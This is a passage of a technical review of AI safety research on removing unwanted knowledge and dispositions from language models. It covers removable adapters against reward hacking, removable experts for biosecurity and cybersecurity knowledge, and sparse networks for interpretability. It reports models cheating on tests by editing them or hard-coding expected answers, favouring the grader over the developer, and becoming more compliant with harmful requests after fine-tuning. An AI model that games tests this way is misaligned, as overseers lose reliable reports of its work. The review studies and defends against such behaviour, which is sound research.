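| What it shares with useful work | Some general knowledge | Most of the skills involved | Potentially everything the model knows |
| Sign of successful removal | The model does badly on the subject and relearns it slowly | The behavior stops where it is still possible | The model no longer pursues the goal by other means either |

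In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguish reward hacking from reward-seeking, a model's tendency to do whatever it believes its grader rewards. A model can hack out of habit, for example by always skipping difficult tests, without representing the grader. A reward-seeking model can also behave well if it believes that the grader rewards good behavior. GRAFT's monitor would flag the habitual hacking but not the well-behaved reward-seeker, so the reward-seeker's attempts would update the kept adapter.

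Højmark and colleagues also measured the motive itself. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents about two ways of writing a loop in code. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers style $f$ and another authority, such as the developer, prefers the opposite. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. They define

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(\text{grader prefers } f) - \text{rate}_f(\text{grader prefers the opposite})$$

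where $\text{rate}_f$ is how often the model uses style $f$. A large positive gap means that the model follows the grader over the other authority.

The gap grew during a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model. Training a 120-billion-parameter open model to hack raised its gap from 33 to 86 points, but the gap changed far less in another model trained to hack. Hacking and the motive behind it therefore often develop together, though not reliably. Researchers could test whether deleting the adapter from a GRAFT model removes the motive along with the behavior by measuring the gap before and after the deletion, but Ward and colleagues didn't do this.

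Training can increase reward hacking even when perfect labels are used to remove every hack from the data. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) collected a model's answers to programming problems under a prompt that encouraged hacking. They removed every answer that contained a hack, then trained models on the rest without the prompt. GPT-4o hacked more after this training, while GPT-4.1, which already hacked often, hacked less. The remaining answers were honest, but about a third followed reasoning that stated an intention to pass the tests. Training probably reinforced this reasoning too, though the researchers hadn't yet tested training on the answers alone. With GRAFT, an honest solution that follows such reasoning would go unflagged and update the kept adapter.

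A goal also depends on much of what a model knows about the world. To trick a test, a model has to understand code, tests and what a grader checks, all of which it also needs to understand for honest work. Developers can therefore target what Cloud and colleagues call the disposition to hack, but not the capability. GRAFT confines changes to this disposition during fine-tuning, while the concept of cheating and the skills for it stay in the frozen base model. This differs from removing biology during pretraining, where most of the network never learns directly from the labeled articles.

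Some of what the removable adapter learned seems to apply to new tasks and new ways of cheating. Ward and colleagues tested the puzzle-trained model on programming exercises with a similar editable test. With both adapters on, it hacked in 39.6% of attempts, compared with 11.5% for the starting model and 9.9% after the removable adapter was deleted. The model with both adapters mostly hacked by writing the expected answers directly into its code, which wasn't possible in the number puzzle.

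This transfer was limited, however. In four of five prompt versions that differed more from the training format, the hacking rate with both adapters on was within about 2 points of the starting model's. A general goal of getting high scores should depend less on the task's format. The adapter probably learned a tendency to cheat in situations that look like the training environment, which is broader than a single trick but narrower than a general goal.

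### Training after the adapter is gone

Ward and colleagues didn't train any GRAFT model further after deleting its adapter, so there is no evidence yet on whether the model stays free of hacking when training continues.

The puzzle results give reason to doubt that the fix would last through further training. After ordinary reinforcement learning, a model that had cheated in 4.7% of attempts cheated in most of them. The GRAFT model still cheated in 1.6% of attempts and had kept all the skills involved. If developers trained it again on the same puzzle without routing, the rewards would still favor cheating, and the model would probably relearn it in weights that the developers want to keep. They could add a new removable adapter for each later round of training, but they would need a monitor that catches enough of the hacks every time.

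## Moving knowledge into removable experts and then training further

The gradient routing experiments on language models either stop once developers delete the removable part or continue training only what is left. Jin and colleagues at the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a method called REX (relocating into removable experts) in October 2026. In their tests, they instead kept the removable experts attached while training their models on another 250 million tokens. They then deleted the experts and measured how much knowledge of the removed subject had returned.

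Unlike GRAM, REX starts from a finished mixture-of-experts model. Jin and colleagues used three open models: Qwen3.5 (35 billion parameters), Intern-S2 (35 billion) and Gemma 4 (26 billion). In each layer, the router picks 8 of 256 experts for every token (8 of 128 in Gemma 4), and one more block processes all tokens. The tests on Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2 are not independent, because InternLM's model card, *Intern S2 Preview*, says Intern-S2 was made by continued pretraining from Qwen3.5.

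### Copying the experts that a subject uses most

The forget data came from the WMDP collections on biosecurity or cybersecurity, and the retain data was educational web text. Jin and colleagues ran the method separately for each subject on each model, for a total of six settings.

They first counted how often the router picks each expert $i$ on the two kinds of data and took the difference:

$$\Delta_i = f_i^{\text{forget}} - f_i^{\text{retain}}$$

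In every layer, they copied the eight experts with the largest difference, and the copies became the removable experts. Without the subtraction, they would mostly have selected experts that the router uses for all kinds of text. They then scaled the eight originals down to between 0.3 and 0.7 of their strength. Leaving the originals at full strength would have made them compete with the copies for biology tokens, while scaling them to zero would have removed much of the model's general ability.

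The next stage borrows its gradient mask from SGTM and adds a block on the removable experts:

| Data | Experts the router can use | Experts that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Forget data | All | Removable |
| Retain data | Original | Original |

The router trains on both kinds of data, while the attention heads, the embeddings and the block that processes all tokens stay frozen. Jin and colleagues expect the original experts to gradually lose their knowledge of biology, because they now train only on general text.

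"Relocating" overstates what happened in four of the six settings, including biology on Qwen3.5, because the removable experts had a learning rate of zero. They remained copies of the original experts with a little random noise, so no knowledge moved into them during this stage. For biology on Qwen3.5, the router's learning rate was 40 to 60 times that of the original experts. The training mainly redirected biology tokens to the copies.

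### Two losses that train the router

Nothing blocks the removable experts in normal use, so the router has to learn when to use them. Jin and colleagues added two losses for this.

The mass loss controls how much weight the removable experts get. For a token $t$, let $z_t$ be their share of the total weight among the eight experts that the router would pick if it could use all of them. With $\bar z$ for the average over tokens and layers, the loss is

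$$L_{\text{mass}} = \begin{cases} \lambda_f \max(0,\ \tau_f - \bar z) & \text{on forget data} \\ \lambda_r \max(0,\ \bar z - \tau_r) & \text{on retain data} \end{cases}$$

A loss term penalizes the model when the removable experts get less than a minimum share $\tau_f$ on forget data or more than a maximum share $\tau_r$ on retain data. For biology on Qwen3.5, the minimum was 75% with a weight $\lambda_f$ of 6, and the maximum was 2% with a weight $\lambda_r$ of 1. An average share of 60% on biology text would add $6 \times 0.15 = 0.9$ to the loss.

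Even with a tiny share, a removable expert can take one of the eight places and push out an original expert. The rank loss addresses this on retain data:

$$L_{\text{rank}} = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\max\left(0,\ \delta - (s_K - h_{\max})\right)\right]$$

Here $h_{\max}$ is the router's highest score for any removable expert, and $s_K$ is its eighth-highest score for an original one. With $\delta = 0.1$, the loss is zero only if every removable expert scores at least 0.1 below the lowest-scoring original expert that the router selects.

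Jin and colleagues tested these components on Intern-S2 by deleting the removable experts and measuring accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, where a lower score means better removal. The gradient mask alone gave 68.4%, and adding the routing losses lowered this to 65.9%. The full method, which also blocks the removable experts on retain data, scored 64.3%. Using the block without the routing losses gave 70.2%, worse than the gradient mask alone. The routing losses therefore seem to matter more than the block, although each figure comes from a single run.

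### What deletion removed before the cleanup

The last step before delivery is a cleanup with RMU, which scrambles a model's activations on forget data. The table shows accuracy on the WMDP questions at each stage. Random guessing would score 25%.

| Setting | Original model | Removable experts trained | Removable experts deleted | After cleanup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 83.2% | 81.8% | 62.9% | 32.4% |
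| Intern-S2, biology | 83.4% | 79.4% | 64.3% | 29.6% |
| Gemma 4, biology | 78.9% | 76.2% | 70.2% | 33.6% |
| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 57.6% | 57.6% | 43.2% | 28.2% |
| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 58.9% | 57.9% | 45.1% | 26.3% |
| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 50.8% | 49.6% | 48.1% | 29.4% |

Deletion alone was at best partly successful, lowering biology accuracy on Intern-S2 from 79.4% to 64.3%. The RMU cleanup then lowered it to 29.6%. When Jin and colleagues applied RMU in the same way to the original Intern-S2, without any removable experts, accuracy fell to 33.3%. Before any further training, copying and deleting experts had therefore lowered accuracy on that model by less than 4 points more than RMU alone. The difference was 9 points on Qwen3.5 and 15 on Gemma 4.

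The loss of biology knowledge depended on which experts were deleted, not on how many. As a control, Jin and colleagues deleted eight randomly chosen original experts from each layer of Intern-S2 and kept the new ones. Biology accuracy averaged 78.9% over five random choices, almost the same as before deletion. General knowledge fell about as much as it did when the new experts were deleted, to roughly 82% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. A stricter control would delete the experts that the original model uses most for biology, which would show how much the copying and training add.

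The router had also learned to separate forget text from general text. The removable experts' share of the weight rose from 17–27% to 65–76% on biology text, and from 15–22% to 35–47% on cybersecurity text, which had much less training because there was less forget data. The share stayed far lower on general text, but for biology on Intern-S2 it was still 20.2%, about ten times the maximum set in the mass loss. A monitor that uses these experts' activity to detect biology would have to allow for a lot of activity on general text.

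Putting the removable experts back into the cleaned Qwen3.5 raised its biology accuracy from 32.4% to 80.8%. Jin and colleagues conclude that these experts store the knowledge. But the rest of the model had scored 62.9% without them before the cleanup, so much of the knowledge was stored there too. The cleanup changed experts in only 3 of the 40 layers. Reattaching the removable experts probably lets biology tokens bypass the scrambled ones, so that the model can again use the knowledge stored in later layers.

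### Another 250 million tokens of training

To test persistence, Jin and colleagues reattached the removable experts to the cleaned models and fine-tuned all the weights on instruction-following examples, without gradient masks or routing losses. After 250 million tokens, they deleted the removable experts again. For comparison, they put models produced by nine unlearning methods through the same training.

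Jin and colleagues define the kept share as the part of the original removal that is still present after training. If $W_B$ is the original model's accuracy on the WMDP questions, $W_0$ the treated model's accuracy before the additional training and $W_{250}$ its accuracy afterwards, then

$$\text{kept share} = \frac{W_B - W_{250}}{W_B - W_0}$$

For biology on Qwen3.5, REX and RMU give

$$\text{REX: } \frac{83.2 - 42.8}{83.2 - 32.4} \approx 80\% \qquad \text{RMU: } \frac{83.2 - 78.3}{83.2 - 44.1} \approx 13\%$$

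The next table gives accuracy after training, with the kept share in parentheses. The middle column comes from an ablation in which Jin and colleagues deleted the removable experts first and then trained only the rest.

| Setting | REX, deletion after training | REX, deletion before training | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 42.8% (80%) | 63.0% (40%) | 78.3% (13%) |
| Intern-S2, biology | 55.0% (53%) | 64.6% (35%) | 82.0% (3%) |
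| Gemma 4, biology | 41.3% (83%) | 55.7% (51%) | 60.8% (36%) |
| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 27.3% (103%) | 35.9% (74%) | 40.6% (56%) |
| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 29.8% (89%) | 35.9% (71%) | 51.2% (33%) |
| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 34.0% (79%) | 35.7% (71%) | 35.7% (63%) |

With deletion after training, REX had the lowest final accuracy in all six settings among the methods that hadn't ruined the model's general abilities. Final accuracy matters because a method that removed very little can still keep a high share of that removal. For example, NPO, another unlearning method, kept 106% of its removal of biology from Qwen3.5 but had removed only 7 points.

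The removable experts also kept their role after further training. Deleting them still lowered biology accuracy by 39 points on Qwen3.5 (48 before the training), 24 on Intern-S2 (32 before) and 35 on Gemma 4 (37 before). No other experiment on gradient routing in language models has repeated the deletion at a later checkpoint, so this is the best evidence so far that a subject can stay in its assigned part of the network through ordinary training.

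The result for biology on Intern-S2 is much weaker. Accuracy without the removable experts rose from 29.6% to 55.0%, so nearly half of the removal was undone. This may be because the cleanup had also damaged the complete model. With the removable experts attached, the cleaned Intern-S2 scored only 61.9% on biology, compared with 80.8% for Qwen3.5. Intern-S2 therefore had more to relearn, and some of that learning may have gone into the weights that remain after deletion. Since Intern-S2 comes from Qwen3.5, the difference also shows that results can vary a lot between models with nearly the same architecture.

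### Deleting before or after training

REX had an advantage over the unlearning methods because its main removal step came after the additional training, while theirs came before it. A developer who controls the training could also run RMU last. Before the additional training, the RMU models scored 44.1% on biology for Qwen3.5, 37.4% for Intern-S2 and 29.2% for Gemma 4. If RMU worked about as well on the fine-tuned models, it would roughly match REX on Qwen3.5 and beat it on the other two at release. Jin and colleagues didn't make this comparison.

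Training after release is different because the public version no longer has the removable experts. The closest test is the ablation that deletes the experts before training. On Qwen3.5, training raised biology accuracy from 32.4% to 63.0%, close to the 62.9% measured after deletion but before the cleanup. On Intern-S2, accuracy rose to 64.6%, compared with 64.3% before the cleanup. The most likely explanation is that training undid the RMU cleanup but not the deletion. On Gemma 4 and in the cybersecurity settings, accuracy stayed 7 to 15 points below the level before the cleanup, so part of the cleanup survived there.

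This fits earlier findings on RMU. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, used RMU to lower an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on biology questions from 69.6% to 13.6%. Fine-tuning on general web text for 1,000 steps then brought accuracy back to 69.5%, though in most of their cases 100 steps were enough for a full recovery.

On biology, REX's lead over the best unlearning method shrank from 20–33 points to 5–13 when the models were trained further after deletion. On cybersecurity, the lead after further training was 4 to 5 points for Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, and there was no lead for Gemma 4. These figures are more relevant to a developer who publishes a model's weights and expects others to fine-tune it. However, they come from models without earlier instruction training, and nobody has yet trained the final public version further.

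### The router's part in keeping the subject in place

Keeping the removable experts attached during training lowered the final biology accuracy by another 10 to 20 points. Jin and colleagues attribute this to the router, which continues to send biology tokens to the removable experts, so most of what the model learns from those tokens goes into weights that developers later delete. The attached experts may also help more simply, by letting the model answer biology questions well during training, which leaves little error to push the scrambled experts back toward their old behavior.

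Both explanations depend on the router still recognizing biology after 250 million tokens. Jin and colleagues measured the router's choices only before this training, so the evidence that it still does is indirect. This is worth checking because *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning significantly changes which experts a model uses.

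The same work presents a tuning method that adapts the experts and leaves the router almost unchanged. A model fine-tuned this way on general instructions without any mathematics kept more of its mathematical ability than one fine-tuned normally.

Router drift can also affect behavior. Earlier work found that harmful requests consistently activate certain experts, and that switching these experts off makes a model much more likely to comply. Kim, Song and colleagues (2025) built on this in *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, fine-tuning three models on 5,500 harmless examples. As training went on, the router's choices on harmful requests drifted further and the models gave more unsafe answers.

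They then penalized changes in the router's choices on 100 harmful requests. In one test, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on data that included 500 harmful examples. The model gave unsafe answers to 62% of harmful requests after ordinary fine-tuning and 5% with the penalty, which added about 2% to training time. A similar penalty on forget data might help REX, particularly on Intern-S2, but nobody has tried it.

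These experts affect what a model is willing to do, which is closer to a goal than knowledge of biology is. REX would still be hard to apply to a tendency such as cheating on tests, because it chooses experts by comparing how often the router uses them on two kinds of text, and honest and cheating solutions can have very similar code.

The router can also make removal look more thorough than it is. *GRIP* (2026) points out that unlearning can train a router to steer questions away from the experts that store the answer, which leaves the knowledge in place. REX avoids this during the cleanup by freezing the router.

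### Harder tests that nobody has run

Jin and colleagues removed the life-science parts from the instruction data. This makes the test easier in one respect, because the model saw little text that would directly teach it biology again. It also gave the removable experts few biology examples to learn from, so the experiment hardly tests whether new biology knowledge would go into them. Ordinary instruction data with medical and biological questions would make the test harder and show where new biology knowledge goes.

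Jin and colleagues did not test relearning on the forget data, which would be a harder test than the one they ran. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, compared twelve unlearning methods on an 8-billion-parameter model. Training on the removed subject for 100 steps restored more knowledge than training on unrelated tasks for 250 steps, even though the unrelated training used batches eight times as large.

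They also measured dangerous knowledge only with multiple-choice questions. Models with nearly the same score on such questions can differ in how much dangerous knowledge their written answers contain. Fan and colleagues found that RMU and NPO reduced multiple-choice accuracy to 27% and 28%, close to the level of guessing. When the models had to write their own answers, the correct information appeared in 16% of the RMU model's answers, 2% of the NPO model's, and 70% of the original model's. NPO's figure is low partly because the method damaged the model, which often produced gibberish.

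### What REX costs

General knowledge scores fell by a few points. With biology removed from Qwen3.5, the final public model scored 78.7% on MMLU, compared with 82.2% for the original model after the same training. Most of the loss was in subjects close to the one removed, which the table separates from the rest. These are ten biology and health subjects for biology, and four computer science subjects for cybersecurity.

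| Setting | Neighboring subjects, original | Neighboring subjects, after cleanup | Neighboring subjects, after training | Other subjects, original | Other subjects, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 86.9% | 66.9% | 72.8% | 81.7% | 79.7% |
| Intern-S2, biology | 88.7% | 68.2% | 76.8% | 84.4% | 83.5% |
| Gemma 4, biology | 81.5% | 59.8% | 66.5% | 73.1% | 71.2% |
| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 81.8% | 58.5% | 65.3% | 82.5% | 81.8% |
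| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 87.4% | 72.1% | 77.4% | 85.0% | 84.2% |
| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 69.7% | 47.3% | 59.2% | 74.5% | 73.8% |

The public models ended 10 to 17 points below the originals on neighboring subjects and at most 2 points below on the others. The overall MMLU score hides the larger drops, especially for cybersecurity, because the four computer science subjects make up only 3% of the questions.

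RMU alone did much less damage to the biology and health subjects. On Intern-S2, it left them at 85.8%, whereas REX lowered them to 68.2% before the additional training. Jin and colleagues think this shows that deletion removes knowledge while RMU only suppresses answers. The persistence results support that view, but the lost knowledge includes much that developers would want to keep.

The loss is smaller for trusted users who get the complete model. After the additional training, its accuracy on the WMDP questions was 2 to 6 points below that of the original model given the same training, so it had kept most of the specialist knowledge these users need.

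## Sparse and clustered networks: separating concepts without labels

Gradient routing and removable experts need labeled data, and labels for a goal are hard to get. Another approach limits the connections in a network so that each concept has to fit into a few components. Developers then don't have to label anything or know in advance which concepts will matter. But they can't choose where a concept goes, so they have to search for it after training.

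### How weight-sparse training works

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers at OpenAI in which most weights are exactly zero. The models learned to predict Python code. In each training step, the optimizer first updates the weights as usual. The training code then keeps the $k$ largest entries of each weight matrix, by absolute value, and sets the others to zero:

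$$W_{t+1} = \text{Top}_k\left(W_t + \Delta W_t\right)$$

At the start, $k$ includes every weight in the matrix. It then falls steadily over the first half of training, to about 1 weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. The code also limits activations, keeping about 1 in 4.

Sparsity discourages a network from spreading a concept across many channels (coordinates of the residual stream). Suppose ten channels carry a concept together and five neurons need to read it. That takes 50 connections, whereas one channel and one neuron would need only one. An ordinary network has all 50 connections anyway, so it loses nothing by spreading the concept out. A sparse network has a limited number of connections, and it could use the other 49 for something else.

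The limit therefore discourages superposition, in which many concepts share the same neurons. It also removes connections between unrelated concepts that exist only because those concepts share neurons. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* calls these connections interference weights.

### The circuit that closes a string

A circuit is the part of a network that carries out one task. Gao and colleagues describe it as a graph whose edges are nonzero weights. Its nodes are individual neurons and attention channels, and the points where a component reads from or writes to one channel of the residual stream.

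One of their circuits closes a string in Python. A string that opens with a double quotation mark has to end with one, and the same goes for single quotation marks. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges:

1. Two neurons in the first feed-forward block respond to the opening mark. One is positive for both kinds of mark, so it detects that there is a quotation mark. The other is positive for double marks and negative for single ones, so it records the type.
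2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal from there to the current position.
3. A positive signal makes the double mark more likely, and a negative signal makes the single mark more likely.

The circuit's two neurons and two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could find such a circuit by following the connections, without examples of the task. They also found that some, but not all, of the nodes have the same meaning throughout the training data.

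A second circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two, which depends on whether the list is inside another list. It detects opening brackets, averages this signal over all the tokens so far, and predicts two brackets if the average is high enough. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 in 10 tokens but only 0.02 in 100, so the researchers predicted that the model would make mistakes on long lists. It did, even without pruning, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

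The bracket circuit is harder to find than the string circuit. Its 6 channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the components the researchers left out of their description have another 1,217. They think the bracket circuit would be difficult to trace without examples of the task. They chose the circuits they studied by hand because they seemed simple, and each took about a day.

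### Are the circuits really smaller?

For a broader test, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that could perform it. They gave every node a switch and trained the switches to keep both the task loss and the number of active nodes low. They held each switched-off node at its average activation over the training data. The target loss was 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

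At equal loss on the training data, circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary dense model. The remaining nodes were sufficient for the task, since the model reached the target loss with everything else switched off. They were also necessary, since switching off only those nodes severely damaged the model's performance.

*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the comparison with models trained on simple stories. Sparse models had smaller circuits on two tasks, but only two of the sparse models did on a third. Drori also found that pruning can produce circuits that the full model doesn't use.

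Drori pruned a model to look for a circuit that performs a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The resulting circuit had about 30 nodes and was over 95% accurate. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes. In other circuits, pruning changed what some nodes responded to. For example, one node responded to male names in the full model but to female names in the pruned one.

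Another test used sentences with two names, where the right pronoun depends on the first name. Drori pruned the model on sentences whose two names had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by using the second name and outputting the opposite pronoun. Many of the circuits failed completely when both names had the same gender, while the full model gave the right pronoun a probability of 81%.

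Normalization explains part of the problem. Transformers rescale their activations to a standard size before computing the output. Pruning shrinks the activations, so rescaling magnifies whatever remains, and a few weak signals can then determine the output. When Drori kept the scale at its original value, the circuits became much larger.

Drori usually set deleted nodes to zero instead of to their average, and suspects that using averages would have given larger but more faithful circuits. The results count against the pruning method, not sparse training itself. For monitoring a concept, the results mean that a node's role in a pruned circuit is only a hypothesis about its role in the full model.

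### Explaining one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked, without pruning the model, whether a short description can predict when a single weight matters. They set the weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote short programs to identify those places, for example by checking whether the current word is *import* or *from*.

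To score a program $f$, they removed the weight everywhere except where $f$ predicts that it matters. With $L_0$ for the loss of the intact model, $L_{\varnothing}$ for the loss without the weight, and $L_f$ for the loss with the weight restored only in the predicted places,

$$\text{recovery}(f) = 1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_{\varnothing} - L_0}$$

A recovery of 1 means that the weight matters only where the program predicts. A program that picks out every position would also score 1, so the test also limited recovery elsewhere and let the program pick out at most half of all positions. To pass, a weight needed a recovery of at least 75% when restored in the predicted places and at most 25% when restored everywhere else.

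The table shows the share of nonzero weights that passed. The strict test requires a weight to pass reliably across ten new samples of text.

| Model | Text used to write the description | New text | Strict test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

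Sparse training helps. Drori's two models have the same architecture, and the sparse one had over six times the share of explained weights. But even in the best model, 85% of nonzero weights failed the strict test.

Most of the descriptions also depended on a single token, and they rarely covered more than two or three neighboring ones. A weight that matters only when an answer cheats on a test would count as unexplained here, even if it had no other function. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore treat their figures as a lower bound. They also point out that someone can know when a weight matters without knowing what it computes.

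### Why sparse models are so expensive

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. By comparison, selective gradient masking has a compute penalty of about 5%.

Much of this is due to hardware. Graphics chips are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100, the units built for this do about 989 trillion operations per second, while the more flexible units that can skip scattered zeros do about 60 trillion. Gao and colleagues found that the flexible units are faster only when fewer than about 1% of weights are nonzero. During training, the code also has to compute an update for every weight, including the zeros, to determine which ones to keep. Better software could narrow the gap, but the researchers don't expect sparse models ever to match the efficiency of dense ones.

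In a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Gao and colleagues improved both by widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same. Training can then select from more possible connections, and each neuron has fewer nonzero ones on average.

Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A survey from a year later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), describes the same limit.

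The tasks are also far simpler than any goal. In a comment on the post announcing the results (leogao, 2025), AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method could scale to the circuits for a model's high-level goals and principles, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues expect that complex behavior in more capable models would produce extremely large circuits that people might need automated tools to understand. Such behavior may not even have a simple description.

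### Using a sparse model to read an ordinary one

Because sparse models need more compute, Gao and colleagues also tried to use them to explain dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside a dense model that was already trained, together with bridges, which convert the activations of one model into those of the other before each attention and feed-forward block. The loss penalized inaccurate conversions. It also penalized differences between the dense model's predictions and those of hybrids, which start the computation in one model and finish it in the other.

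The researchers then changed a single channel in the sparse model and translated the change back to the dense model. In one test, they gave the models a string opened with a double quotation mark and set the channel for quote type to its value for a single quotation mark. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. These preliminary results suggest that a sparse model can help locate a concept in a dense one.

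Gao and colleagues propose training bridged models on narrow subjects such as deception, refusal or goal-seeking, which would take less compute than explaining a whole model. Nobody has published a test of this yet.

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate a trained weight matrix as the product of two sparse ones, $W \approx AB$, without training a second model. Each column of $A$ and the matching row of $B$ form a unit that reads from a few channels and writes to a few others. The researchers can switch off each unit separately. On models of up to 27 billion parameters, their circuits needed fewer connections than those of competing methods at the same accuracy. However, they replaced only one matrix at the largest size, and replaced all the attention and feed-forward matrices only in GPT-2 Small, a much smaller model.

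Both approaches help people find a concept after ordinary training. They don't change how the dense model stores it, so the concept may still be spread out.

### Penalties that split a network into clusters

Sparse training limits the number of connections but not which parts of the network they join. Liu, Gan and Tegmark proposed a method in 2023, brain-inspired modular training, that encourages a network to form separate groups of neurons. It gives each neuron a position in space and penalizes long connections:

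$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_{i,j} d_{ij}\,|w_{ij}|$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the weight between neurons $i$ and $j$, $d_{ij}$ is the distance between them, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Doubling the length of a connection doubles its penalty, so neurons that work together tend to end up close to each other. The training code also occasionally swaps the positions of neurons if that shortens their connections. On simple tasks, such as learning a formula or adding numbers in modular arithmetic, the modules became visible in a drawing of the network.

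Golechha and colleagues used a more direct penalty in 2025. They divide the neurons into clusters and measure clusterability, the share of squared weights that connect neurons in the same cluster:

$$C = \frac{\sum_{i,j \text{ in the same cluster}} w_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}^2}$$

Training then minimizes $L_{\text{task}} - \lambda C$. $C$ is about 0.25 for a network with four equal clusters and no particular structure, and 1 when there are no connections between clusters. Golechha and colleagues applied this to image classifiers, a transformer for modular addition and language models. The trained networks were more modular and had smaller circuits with less overlap.

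Both penalties discourage connections that might be useful for the task, and it is unclear how much this would reduce a large language model's performance. They also do not determine which concept goes into which cluster. Even if a developer set a cluster's boundaries in advance, it could end up containing half of biology and an unrelated subject. The developer would need labels to reserve the cluster for biology, as with removable experts.

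### Are ordinary neurons already readable?

The case for sparse training, despite its inefficiency, depends on ordinary neurons being hard to understand. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that most are not. Cammarata examined the positive and negative activations of neurons in Qwen3-32B, counting each neuron's two sides separately. In a preliminary estimate, about 90% of these sides had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% were not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, by its most generous measure.

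Cammarata attributes most of the apparent mixing to neurons gradually expanding what they detect. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which contains neither sequence. Someone who saw only the end result might think the neuron combined unrelated things.

Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1, an early image classifier whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. With an improved architecture but the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were interpretable. This suggests that developers may be able to make neurons more interpretable without limiting connections, and much more efficiently.

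As Cammarata acknowledges, the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be to be ignored. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used tests that depend less on such judgments in a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. When they set the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations to zero for each token in a 35-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, the loss rose by only 2.9%. Given a description of a neuron, a language model could distinguish passages that activated it from random text with 95% accuracy. They still found some neurons with several unrelated functions.

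Other researchers reached similar conclusions. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a model's computations about as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do, which are separate networks trained to re-express a model's activations using a few active features at a time. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons add to the residual stream. One neuron in an 8-billion-parameter model adds "John" for two unrelated subjects, a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

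Despite the apparent conflict, these findings may be compatible with those of Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, who could explain almost no weights in dense models. A neuron can have a clear function even if none of its thousands of incoming weights does, because each weight may contribute only a little in many situations. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also tested much smaller dense models than Cammarata's, and their test was stricter about predicting effects on the loss.

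A more serious difficulty for localization is that a concept can be spread across many neurons even when those neurons are readable. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so people can read how the model recalls it, but deleting one or two of them wouldn't remove the fact.

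The number of active neurons also grows with the model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested how many neurons 23 open models need per token to keep the loss within 2.9% of normal. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even if each of these neurons had a clear description, a person could not check them all by hand.

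Concepts may also mix in other parts of the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects little superposition in neurons but thinks something like it occurs in the residual stream, which needs compression much more. If so, readable neurons wouldn't make it easier to assign each concept its own channel of that stream. Sparse training does push concepts toward separate channels, because it limits how many channels each component can use.

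These results weaken the argument that large models need sparse training to become readable. The argument that sparse training makes circuits smaller still holds, since Gao and colleagues compared sparse models with dense ones directly. But so far they have shown this only for small models and very simple tasks.

### Does a circuit stay where it formed?

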